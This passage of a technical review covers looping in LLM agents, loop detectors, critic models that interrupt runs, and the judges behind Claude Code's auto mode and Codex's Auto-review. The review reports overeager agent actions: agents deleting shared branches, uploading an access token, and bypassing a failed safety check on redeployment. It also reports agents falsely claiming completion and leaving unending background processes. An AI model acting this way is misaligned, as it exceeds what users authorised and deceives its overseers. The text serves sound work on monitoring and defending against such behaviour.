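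A penalty for looping adds to the correction. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 per loop flag and the judge's recall exceeds its false-positive rate by 0.73, the estimate for GPT-4o in AgentRewardBench if half of the runs looped. The average penalty is then 0.146 higher for runs that loop than for runs that don't, and the tipping point moves from 86% to 95%. As with side effects, the penalty does nothing if the agent loops in every attempt. Such an agent first needs training on examples of good runs, which Liu and colleagues also recommend.

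Their own remedy is to train the agent at the same time as a critic that classifies actions as good or bad. This should separate its internal representations of the two, so that reinforcing a good action has less effect on a similar bad one. Most of the labels need no judge. A step counts as bad if the same observation recurs later, a sign that the agent went in a circle, and the last step of a successful run counts as good. Because this produced too few good examples, they used DeepSeek V3 as a judge to find more. They also added instructions about the agent's most common mistakes to its prompt.

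| Agent and benchmark | Success with GRPO | With the critic task added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 80.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ScienceWorld | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 89.7% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 57.7% | 63.5% |

ScienceWorld consists of text-based science experiments. The largest gain was on types of household task that the smaller agent had not been trained on, where success rose from 69.7% to 81.5%. These are success rates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer loops.

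### Detecting a loop during a run

The simplest protection against loops is a limit on how much an agent can do. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the limits that agent software commonly sets on turns, time, retries and spending. These limits eventually stop every loop, but because they don't detect loops, they also stop some long runs that were making progress.

The next cheapest is a set of rules about repeated actions. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, checks everything since the user's last message for five patterns:

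- The same action produces the same result at least four times.
- The same action produces an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
- Two pairs of action and result alternate for at least six cycles.
- The history repeatedly exceeds the length that the model can read.

When the detector finds one of these patterns, the software can halt the run. The comparison ignores timestamps and ID numbers but includes the agent's stated thought, so an agent that rewords its reasoning before each identical click might escape the first rule.

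Repetition is sometimes useful. An agent waiting for a program to compile has to check on it several times (polling), and retrying after a network error is often sensible. *Tool-loop detection*, from the documentation of another agent system, OpenClaw, describes a rule that allows for this by checking whether the results change. By default, the rule warns at 10 repeated calls. It blocks at 20, but only if the results are also identical. After 30 calls without progress, a general circuit breaker applies. The comparison of results leaves out details that change by themselves, such as how long a command took.

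This detector is off unless the user enables it, and OpenClaw recommends turning it on for smaller models because the strongest ones rarely need it. A narrower guard is on by default. After the software shortens an overlong history, this guard ends the run if the agent makes the same call with the same result three times.

A rule is enough to detect a loop when the action and the result are both identical and there is no reason to wait. But it can mistake useful polling for a loop if a server correctly answers "pending" for an hour. It can also miss a loop if the agent varies the details without changing its approach, for instance by searching for a missing file under six slightly different names. A judge helps here because telling these cases apart requires understanding the goal. The loop test in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) can use either a similarity threshold or a language model's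 yes-or-no verdict to decide whether consecutive steps repeat the same action or intention.

Rules and judges also work well together. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) uses a rule to find suspicious repetition in agents that operate a desktop computer, counting clicks close to each other as clicks on the same target. When the rule finds such repetition, the agent's own model checks whether the agent is really stuck, though a developer could use a separate judge for this check.

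Other detectors are designed to catch loops before the repetition becomes obvious. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied command-line agents and found that the entropy of their actions began to fall tens or even hundreds of turns before a loop. Their detector uses a statistical test to check whether recent entropy tends to be lower than in runs that didn't loop. It needs the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, which some providers withhold. Competent agents also become predictable on routine work, so a fall in entropy is a reason to check the run but doesn't prove that the agent is looping.

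Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor for several kinds of failure, including loops. It works in three stages:

1. Software turns each step into a list of at least 43 numbers. They describe the content of the output, how certain the model was, and details such as the tool, the response time and any errors.
2. Small networks fitted only to healthy runs predict the numbers for the next step. The size of the prediction error measures how surprising the step is.
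3. The monitor accumulates the surprise over time and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold:

total after this step = max(0, previous total + surprise − allowance)

The allowance covers ordinary variation, so one odd step soon fades from the total, while a long series of slightly odd steps adds up. If each step of a loop has a surprise of 1 and the allowance is 0.5, the total grows by 0.5 per step and reaches a threshold of 4 after eight steps. Dubey set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy runs would trigger an alarm.

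With that setting, the monitor caught 71% of failures and had an AUROC of 0.872 (0.5 would be guessing). These figures come from a simulation in which Dubey generated the numbers directly, without a language model. On the study's 2,823 recorded runs of actual agents, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the set of runs. It also had to be fitted to each agent separately. A monitor calibrated on a Qwen model did hardly better than guessing on a Llama model (AUROC 0.527) and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the Llama model, its AUROC was 0.885.

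The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step, while having a second language model judge every step can cost more than running the agent. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on a sample of 161 prompts. It caught 55% of failures overall and raised false alarms in 5% of healthy cases. It caught every case where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases where the agent had received corrupted content. The monitor caught the corrupted-content cases reliably.

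If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps and its errors are independent, checking every step would raise at least one false alarm in about 92% of healthy 50-step runs. If a rule first picked out two suspicious steps in each run and the judge checked only those, about 10% of healthy runs would have a false alarm.

### Temperature, summaries and other candidates

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next word. Raising it makes exact repetition less likely. Pipis and colleagues found that this reduces looping in reasoning models but call it a stopgap, because the underlying errors remain and the reasoning stays much longer than necessary. Summarising the history works on the cause more directly, since it removes the repeated actions that the model would otherwise copy. Duan and colleagues tried both and measured how often agents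 looped:

| Model | No intervention | Higher temperature when a loop threatens | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature prevented slightly more loops, while summarising better preserved the accuracy of strong models. Neither stopped most loops. Developers should also be cautious about making an agent's actions more random if it can delete files or send email, since that could replace a harmless loop with a side effect.

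Lee and Choi use randomness only to generate proposals. Once their system has confirmed a loop, the agent proposes four actions from the same screen. Software discards the ones that would continue the loop, and the agent chooses from the rest. Stuck agents usually proposed more than one distinct action. All four proposals were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in only 8.4%. For example, one agent that kept pasting from an empty clipboard also proposed typing the web address.

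The software also discards any proposal to declare the task finished. Giving these agents more steps or a longer history had mostly replaced loops with false claims of completion, so without this rule an agent could leave the loop the same way. A training penalty for loops would also give agents an incentive to claim completion falsely.

The gains were modest. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8% with a limit of 50 steps. A larger Qwen model improved from 35.3% to 38.8%, but its setup also checked the agent's claims that it had finished, so only part of that gain can come from escaping loops.

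### How to word the feedback

Lee and Choi developed this method after finding that written warnings did little. When their larger agent received written feedback about a loop, it repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of the cases ended in failure. After repeatedly failing to turn on a switch, one agent wrote a reflection that only restated the instruction to turn it on.

The wording can make a difference, at least for small models. In the games study from October 2026, Gumaan changed how the history recorded a failed move in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. The table converts the average effects on three models into the chance of repeating the move, relative to the ordinary record:

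| What the model reads after the failure | Relative chance of repeating the move |
|---|---|
| The move and an error message (ordinary record) | 1 |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed moves | 1.03 |
| The same, with the move quoted in the error message | 2.2 |
| The move failing twice | 5.4 |
| A description of the failure that leaves out the move | 0.44 |
| A bare note that an attempt failed | 0.49 |

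Telling the models not to repeat a failed move had no measurable effect. Across all eight models in the study, a description such as "the chosen column was already full" removed 76% of the increase in repetition that the ordinary record had caused. The bare note did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the move rather than from explaining the failure. For two of the models, the description made repetition more likely.

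These tests again relied mostly on moves that the models would not have chosen. For moves that a model strongly favoured, the description was worse than the ordinary record, reducing repetition from 91% to 60% instead of 38%. The advantage also disappeared when two of the models played whole games:

| Treatment of failed moves | Failed moves that exactly repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|
| Ordinary record | 72% |
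| With the instruction not to repeat | 71% |
| Description without the move | 75% |
| Attempt deleted, then retried | 94% |
| Ordinary record, with failed moves banned | 3% |
| Description without the move, with failed moves banned | 0% |

Deleting the attempt did worst because the models always chose their most probable output, so the same history led to the same move again. Undoing an agent's action and letting it retry has the same weakness unless something in its context changes. The ban made it impossible for the models to repeat a failed move, but it hardly improved play because they switched to different illegal moves. These two models were very weak players, and the study included no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the large models behind commercial agents.

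In the self-distillation experiments, too, quoting a mistake made the teacher more likely to repeat it. A judge's warning should probably describe what went wrong without quoting the action, and the software should separately block an exact repeat.

### A written diagnosis

A diagnosis gives the agent more information than a warning, because it explains the failure and can propose a different approach. *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a method with two processes. The fast one uses written criticism to refine the agent's approach every three steps. The slower one starts only when the agent has stopped making progress, as measured by five low progress scores in a row. It writes a diagnosis that covers what triggers the failure, why it happens and a fix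 that it has verified. The agent then continues the same run.

On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the method raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 35.1% to 75.4% and GPT-5's from 46.3% to 88.1%. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, came within 6.7 points of the new method, and a tree search called LATS came within 2.7 points with the same amount of computing. Other ways of using extra computation can therefore produce most of the improvement over the plain agent, and the gating and diagnosis account for a few points at most.

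A more detailed diagnosis isn't always better. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, many of them arithmetic errors, and returned each agent to the last step where it had gathered facts. Rerunning the agents from there without feedback recovered 16% of the runs. Telling them which check they had failed recovered 45%, and giving them the exact finding with the figures recovered 36%. The difference between 45% and 36% is too small to show which wording is better, but the agents evidently didn't need the correct answer to recover.

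Retrying did not help with loops in Dubey's tests, because the tools were broken and returned the same bad results. Different wording cannot fix a broken tool, so the agent needs another tool or a person has to take over.

### A hard stop

When nothing else works, stopping the run limits the waste. In Dubey's tests, a circuit breaker ended all five looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30. The right limit depends on how much harm a false alarm would do, since stopping a run loses all its unfinished work, and even a milder interruption can make a working agent fail.

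Stopping an agent may not stop the processes it started. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents with access to email, chat and files that responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition. A loop like this is a side effect that can continue after the agent stops, and a limit on the agent's turns doesn't end it. The software has to track and end these processes separately.

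## When interrupting an agent makes it worse: the critic experiments of 2026

An interruption that gets one agent out of a loop can derail another that was about to succeed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured how often each happens when a separate judge model, usually called a critic in this role, predicts failure and interrupts the run. Their critic predicted failure well, yet it lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

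The critic was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 7,636 steps from agents' runs. Each step was labelled with the success or failure of the whole run. On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. Whenever its predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning that it might lead to failure, depending on the experiment. An agent could take up to 15 steps and be interrupted up to three times.

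### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the critic, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows them for Qwen-3-8B on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that take several facts to answer:

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without critic | 35 | 7 (rescued) | 42 |
| Succeeds without critic | 11 (spoiled) | 47 | 58 |
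| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The critic rescued seven runs and spoiled eleven, so the agent lost four points. Three rates describe the result:

- p is the share of runs that fail without the critic, here 42 ÷ 100 = 0.42.
- r is the share of those failures that the critic rescues, here 7 ÷ 42 = 0.17.
- d is the share of successes that the critic spoils, here 11 ÷ 58 = 0.19.

Rescued runs make up p × r of all runs, and spoiled runs make up (1 − p) × d, so

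change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The critic helps if p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d. Adding p × d to both sides gives p × (r + d) > d, and therefore

p > d ÷ (r + d)

In the example, interrupting the agent helps only if it fails more than 53% of the time. The agent failed 42% of the time, so interrupting it would ruin more runs than it rescued.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the three rates in a small pilot before switching a critic on. Their own pilot used 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, with p at 0.89, r at 0.12 and d at 0.56:

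threshold = 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

predicted gain = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

The agent failed more often than the threshold requires, so the critic should raise the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points. Undoing actions raised it by 4.7 points in the pilot, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because the rates used to make it came from the same runs. The percentages fit 150 runs in which the critic rescued 16 of 134 failures and spoiled 9 of 16 successes, a net gain of seven runs, or 4.7%.

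The full set of 202 tasks tests whether the pilot's rates still hold. The agent failed 94% of the time without the critic, and at that failure rate the pilot's rates predict a gain of about 8 points. Undoing actions added only one or two points. The pilot's prediction was right about the direction but too large, which is unsurprising because its estimate of d depends on 16 successful runs.

### Results on three benchmarks

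The main experiments also included GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 as agents, and GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use tasks. There were four versions of the critic. Each either undid actions or gave warnings, and used either its raw probabilities or ones that the researchers had adjusted to make them less overconfident. The last column gives the range across the four versions:

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic |
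|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

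No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, which was below the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect.

MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA fell by at least 26 points when the critic interrupted it. Even if the critic fixed no failures, it must have turned about 41% of the agent's successes into failures. The share of questions MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%, because it kept retrying until it ran out of steps. With raw probabilities, the critic interrupted GLM-4.7 almost as often (2.5 times per question, compared with 2.8 for MiniMax), but undoing GLM's actions left its success rate unchanged. The two agents evidently reacted differently to being interrupted.

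### Why good predictions did harm

Nearly all the damage on HotPotQA came from interruptions at the first or second step, in runs where the agent would have answered correctly at once. In one run, the agent knew which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic interrupted and the agent started searching. The searching triggered more interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without giving the answer. The rescued runs followed the same pattern with a wrong first guess, because a warning that only casts doubt on an answer has the same effect on right and wrong ones. In one of these, the agent was asked which show a certain presenter was best known for and first guessed *Saturday Night Live*. After three interruptions, it researched the question and found the right show, *The Late Late Show*.

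The critic interrupted good runs despite its high AUROC. In the sample of 100 questions, 78 runs were interrupted at least three times, but only 42 would have failed without the critic, so at least 36 runs that would have succeeded were interrupted three or more times. A high AUROC means only that the critic ranks runs well, and it can still score most of the good ones above the threshold. This critic had also learned to predict a run's outcome, which doesn't show which action was at fault. Undoing the latest action may therefore remove a sound step and leave the real mistake in place.

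Even a critic that correctly spots a mistake may interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs, without intervening. Agents recovered by themselves from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, and the median recovery took two or three steps. A critic should ideally interrupt only for the remaining errors, but these are hard to recognise in advance. The best method tested caught between 59% and 75% of them, depending on the agent.

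### Larger critics, other thresholds and other wording

Vasudev and colleagues tried several ways to improve the critic. They trained one with 14 billion parameters, but its AUROC was 0.905 with the same settings and 0.927 at best, probably because the training data were too limited for a larger model to learn more. They did not test how agents performed with this critic. For the small critic, they varied the threshold and compared it with simple rules for when to undo an action, using Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA:

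| When the software undoes an action | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| Critic's estimate of failure above 70% | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| Critic's estimate of failure above 60% | 51.0% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |

At the standard threshold, the trained critic was only two points better than random interruptions at the same rate. No threshold between 40% and 90% matched the agent's success rate without interruptions. Waiting until step 5 to interrupt avoided much of the damage, but this does not suit every task. On ALFWorld, undoing only late actions lowered Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% without a critic to 4.3%.

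Changing the warning's wording had opposite effects on two agents. When the agent's own model wrote a short explanation to replace the standard warning, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without a critic. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The explanation was longer than the warning but contained no new evidence, because the agent's model wrote it from the same record of the run.

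### Choosing among finished attempts

A perfect critic would interrupt only runs that were going to fail. It would spoil nothing, so the gain would be p × r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling on HotPotQA by counting interruptions only in runs that had failed without the critic. They compared it with a different use of a critic, in which the agent makes two complete attempts and a perfect grader picks the better one:

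| Agent | No critic | Perfect critic during the run | Perfect choice between two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

The perfect critic adds 4 to 8 points, and choosing between two attempts adds 7 to 11. For Qwen-3-8B, these gains mean that interrupting the agent rescued about 18% of its failures, while starting again without a critic succeeded on about 26% of them.

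The advantage of choosing between attempts depends on the grader, however. When the real critic had to choose between a successful and a failed attempt, it was right in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. These samples are too small to show whether it did better than guessing. Choosing has worked more reliably for written answers, as in the best-of-n experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Choosing also requires running the whole task twice, so an agent that works outside a sandbox has two chances to cause a side effect before the critic chooses.

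The success of fresh attempts also makes r and d harder to interpret. If an agent's results vary from run to run, some runs will switch between failure and success even when the critic does nothing useful. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this variation by continuing each run from the same point with and without an intervention. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, always chose its most probable output. The intervention made the agent look around its ALFWorld room again. In some runs, the researchers first replaced an observation with an outdated one.

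| What the agent had seen | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct observation | 2 | 6 |
| Outdated observation | 17 | 10 |

These counts cover 106 tasks. The same intervention mostly helped when something was wrong and mostly did harm otherwise. The new information was only part of the reason it helped. In a separate set of tasks, looking again rescued ten runs, and eight of these also succeeded when the software hid what the agent saw, so an interruption can apparently help just by changing the agent's course.

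Xiao and colleagues then trained a small statistical model to predict the outcome with and without intervention. The system intervened only if the expected rescues outweighed the expected spoiled runs, with each spoiled run counting double. Over 300 runs, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 rescues and 2 spoiled runs. A simpler rule that intervened whenever an error seemed likely gained 2.0 points at a similar rate of intervention, so the evidence that predicting both outcomes works better is still weak.

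### Feedback with a diagnosis

Some experiments show that the critic can matter as much as the agent, although Vasudev and colleagues' claim that r and d depend mainly on the agent may be true of bare warnings. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents written guidance every five or ten steps. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, from 20.4% to 16.8%. A critic of the same size raised it to 34.8% after training on critiques by Claude Opus 4.6 and on comparisons of good and bad advice.

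Across six agents, the best of the small trained critics added 5.6 to 16.0 points. These agents solved only 3% to 22% of the issues on their own, so most of the runs a critic could interrupt would have failed anyway.

The critics described the agent's error and suggested a general direction, leaving the commands and code to the agent. When Gandhi and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 give detailed advice instead, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the issues, compared with 26.8% with general advice. But much of the improvement came from copying. In 23 of 50 sampled cases, more than 30% of the final code came directly from the critic. The small critics could not write code as good as Opus's, and the one trained to give general advice worked slightly better than the one trained to give detailed advice.

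Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPRA*, went further and had the critic run its own checks. Their agent, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, entered competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, making five attempts at each. The critic was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each review had four steps:

1. After every 10 turns, or 20 on harder tasks, and whenever the agent tries to finish, the system pauses the agent. The critic can read the agent's files but can't change them.
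2. The critic scores the work on a list of criteria, running code to test what the agent has reported. For each criterion it estimates how relevant it is at this stage and how likely the agent is to have met it.
3. It can add criteria for the particular task. Of the initial 19, 17 came from comparing strong and weak attempts in earlier runs.
4. The agent gets only the relevant criteria that it has probably failed, each with the evidence and a suggested fix.

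In one competition, the agent had to recognise spoken commands. A wrong file path made every test recording load as silence without an error message, so the agent labelled all 158,538 "unknown". The critic noticed that the predictions were identical, traced them to the path and told the agent how to correct it.

The table shows the average share of the leaderboard that the agent's best attempt beat, counting failed submissions as zero:

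| Setup | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Files deleted between attempts, no critic | 44.5% | 21.3% |
| Files kept between attempts, no critic | 60.8% | 25.5% |
| Files kept, DataPRM as critic | 54.6% | 23.1% |
| Files kept, AdaPRA without running code | 63.0% | 31.8% |
| Files kept, AdaPRA with fixed criteria | 67.3% | 31.8% |
| Files kept, full AdaPRA | 69.0% | 36.1% |

Much of the improvement on easier tasks came from keeping the agent's files between attempts. The critic itself added 8.2 points on those tasks and 10.6 on harder ones. DataPRM, a smaller critic that also runs code but scores individual steps as correct or incorrect, made the agent perform worse than it did without a critic. Both critics worked with the same agent and delivered feedback in the same way, so AdaPRA's advantage over DataPRM must come from the critic's ability or the content of its feedback.

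The average result also depended on how often the critic interrupted. In single attempts at the easier tasks, it was 48.4% without a critic, 52.7% with a review every 5 turns, 56.4% with one every 10 and 49.9% with one every 20. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, AdaPRA improved the result on 25 tasks and worsened it on 11. Even useful feedback may therefore spoil some runs, although chance accounts for part of these differences.

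Unlike a bare warning, AdaPRA gives the agent evidence that it can check and a specific next step, and lets it keep its work. The first scheduled review comes after 10 turns, so it can't disrupt an immediate correct answer. An earlier version reported all criteria, including those the agent had met. The agent then acted much the same whether or not the report contained a failure, apparently because the praise obscured the criticism. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that specific feedback worked better, reducing false blocks to 2.9%, less than a third of the rate with a generic intervention.

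The comparison with the Intervention Paradox is indirect, though. AdaPRA used a much stronger critic, which accounted for 75% of the cost on harder tasks. The tasks were also more forgiving, since a Kaggle entry can nearly always improve and the agent can restore an earlier version if a suggestion fails.

Detailed feedback can also send an agent after an impossible goal. In a task about predicting the strength of concrete, AdaPRA's critic added a criterion that the predictions should vary at least 80% as much as the real values. For a well-calibrated model,

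ratio of variation = √(1 − (typical error ÷ standard deviation of real values)²)

With an error of 12.1 and a standard deviation of 16.4, the ratio is about 0.68. Reaching 0.80 would have required an error of about 9.8. When the agent followed the critic's advice, the ratio rose slightly but the predictions became less accurate, and the critic never withdrew the criterion.

### Adding the cost of harm

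Success rates alone aren't enough to decide whether to interrupt an agent that might cause serious side effects. The formula gives no credit for stopping an agent that was about to send a false tip to the police. If the agent would otherwise have completed its task, the formula even counts the interruption as a spoiled run. A critic trained to predict failure would also miss such cases.

The formula can include harm with one more term. Let H be the cost of a side effect, measured in successful tasks, and let h₀ and h₁ be the shares of runs that cause it without and with the critic. Then

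change in value = p × r − (1 − p) × d + H × (h₀ − h₁)

The critic is worth using if the result exceeds the cost of running it. Suppose 1% of runs cause a serious side effect and the critic prevents 80% of these, so that h₀ − h₁ is 0.008. If the critic lowers the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, the smallest loss for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the side effect must be at least as bad as losing about three successful tasks for the critic to be worthwhile. If it lowers the rate by 26 points, as with MiniMax-M2.1, that threshold rises to about 33 tasks.

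A similar rule applies to a single action that the critic has flagged. Blocking it is worthwhile when

q × e × H > s₀ − s₁

Here q is the probability that the action is harmful, e is the probability that blocking it prevents the harm, s₀ is the probability of completing the task if the software allows the action, and s₁ is the probability of completing it if the software blocks the action. The value of e is below 1 because a blocked agent may find another way to do the same thing.

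On side effects in AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o was right in only 8% of its flags. If a critic with that precision flags an action, blocking works 90% of the time, and blocking lowers the chance of success from 60% to 40%, then the action is worth blocking when its harm, H, is greater than the loss of 0.2 ÷ (0.08 × 0.9), or about 2.8, successful tasks. An unwanted bookmark does much less harm than that, but deleting a customer database does enough to justify a block even if the critic were right only once in a thousand flags.

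If the agent can reverse a side effect, H is only the cost of restoring the earlier state plus any harm done in the meantime. The software can then let the agent continue and leave it time to correct itself. It can't wait in the same way before an agent sends an email or submits a form. A developer can therefore reserve blocking for actions that are hard to undo, which also keeps the critic from interrupting harmless early steps. (Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents, have checks that block risky actions before they run.)

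The pilot that Vasudev and colleagues recommend can estimate r and d in this rule from ordinary tasks, but serious side effects may be too rare to appear. If 1% of runs cause one, a pilot of 50 runs has a 61% chance of containing none. To measure h₀ and h₁, a developer therefore needs sandboxed tasks designed to elicit harmful actions, and an estimate of how often such situations arise in real use.

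## Blocking harmful actions before they run: Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review

Two widely used coding agents now have a judge that can stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's Claude Code has auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex has Auto-review. In both, the judge decides whether to allow actions that the user previously had to approve.

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they do read some requests carefully, but they seem to approve single commands mostly out of habit. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips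 permission requests. The judge therefore often checks actions that would otherwise be reviewed by a tired user or by nobody.

Both features have spread quickly. Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March and reached all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for individual and team subscriptions in August, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists it as the starting mode for new terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. OpenAI released Auto-review in April. In October it stopped counting the reviews against the usage limits of people signed in with a ChatGPT account, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *ChatGPT版Jev来了，一口气四连更* (2026). The reviews had previously used 2% to 10% of a plan's allowance. OpenAI's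 always-on personal agents also have a separate check before they act, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

### Overeager actions

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents misbehaved. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls these actions overeager because the agents were trying to help but did more than the user intended.

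*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overeagerness as a problem of authorisation rather than capability. An overeager action is often a sensible step towards the goal, so a judge that only checks whether the action helps with the task will let it through. The judge also has to infer what the user has allowed, and users rarely list what is forbidden.

Anthropic adapted several cases from the log to illustrate what auto mode should block:

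| What the agent did | Why auto mode should block it |
|---|---|
| Asked to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete every branch on the shared server that matched a pattern | The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the deletion is irreversible |
| Told "cancel my job", it chose the job with the most similar name | The job could belong to someone else |
| After a login error, it searched settings files for other credentials | They may be meant for a different task |
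| After a safety check failed, it retried a deployment with an option that skips the check | The deployment could affect infrastructure that others share |
| To get help with a fault, it tried to post a script on an outside code-sharing service | The user may consider the script confidential |

Auto mode has since stopped similar actions inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the judge blocked it. In another session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units a computing cluster uses to run programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

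### From a proposed action to a decision

Auto mode handles each proposed action as follows:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. They also allow commands that the user has approved in advance, unless the approval is so broad that it would cover almost any program.
2. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review these edits through version control.
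3. Nearly everything else goes to the judge. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes to files outside the project and tasks that the agent hands to another agent.
4. A fast filter answers yes or no to blocking the action, without reasoning first. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the action runs.
5. If the filter flags the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons before it decides. Only the last instruction differs, so the software can reuse most of the computation from the first reading.
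6. If the judge still objects, the agent gets a refusal with a reason in place of the tool's result. An instruction tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.
7. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and returns the decisions to the user. If the agent is running without a user present, the software ends the run.

The judge at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The judge then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already lists, and finally what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says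 otherwise, and it does not take a question such as "Can we fix this?" as permission to make the fix.

When the agent delegates a task to a second agent, the judge checks the task before the second agent starts. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as though it came from a user, so a judge that watched only the second agent would treat everything it did as authorised.

A few decisions don't depend on what the judge thinks the user wants. The judge should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for it, so a user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Claude Code also asks for confirmation before it deletes certain critical folders.

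### Why the judge doesn't read the agent's explanations

Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the judge reads the record. An agent trying to delete a branch might write that the branch is its own, or that the user implicitly agreed earlier. A judge might accept such a claim, as judges of web agents often did in AgentRewardBench.

The software also removes the results that tools return. What remains is the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic tested other combinations on its set of overeager actions:

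- With the agent's messages and the tool results included, the judge performed worse. Anthropic thinks that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence.
- With tool calls alone, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

Without tool results, the judge can't check where a detail came from. If a user asks an agent to cancel a job and the agent chooses job "abc123", the judge can't check whether the agent found that ID by looking up the user's jobs or made it up.

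### Errors on real actions

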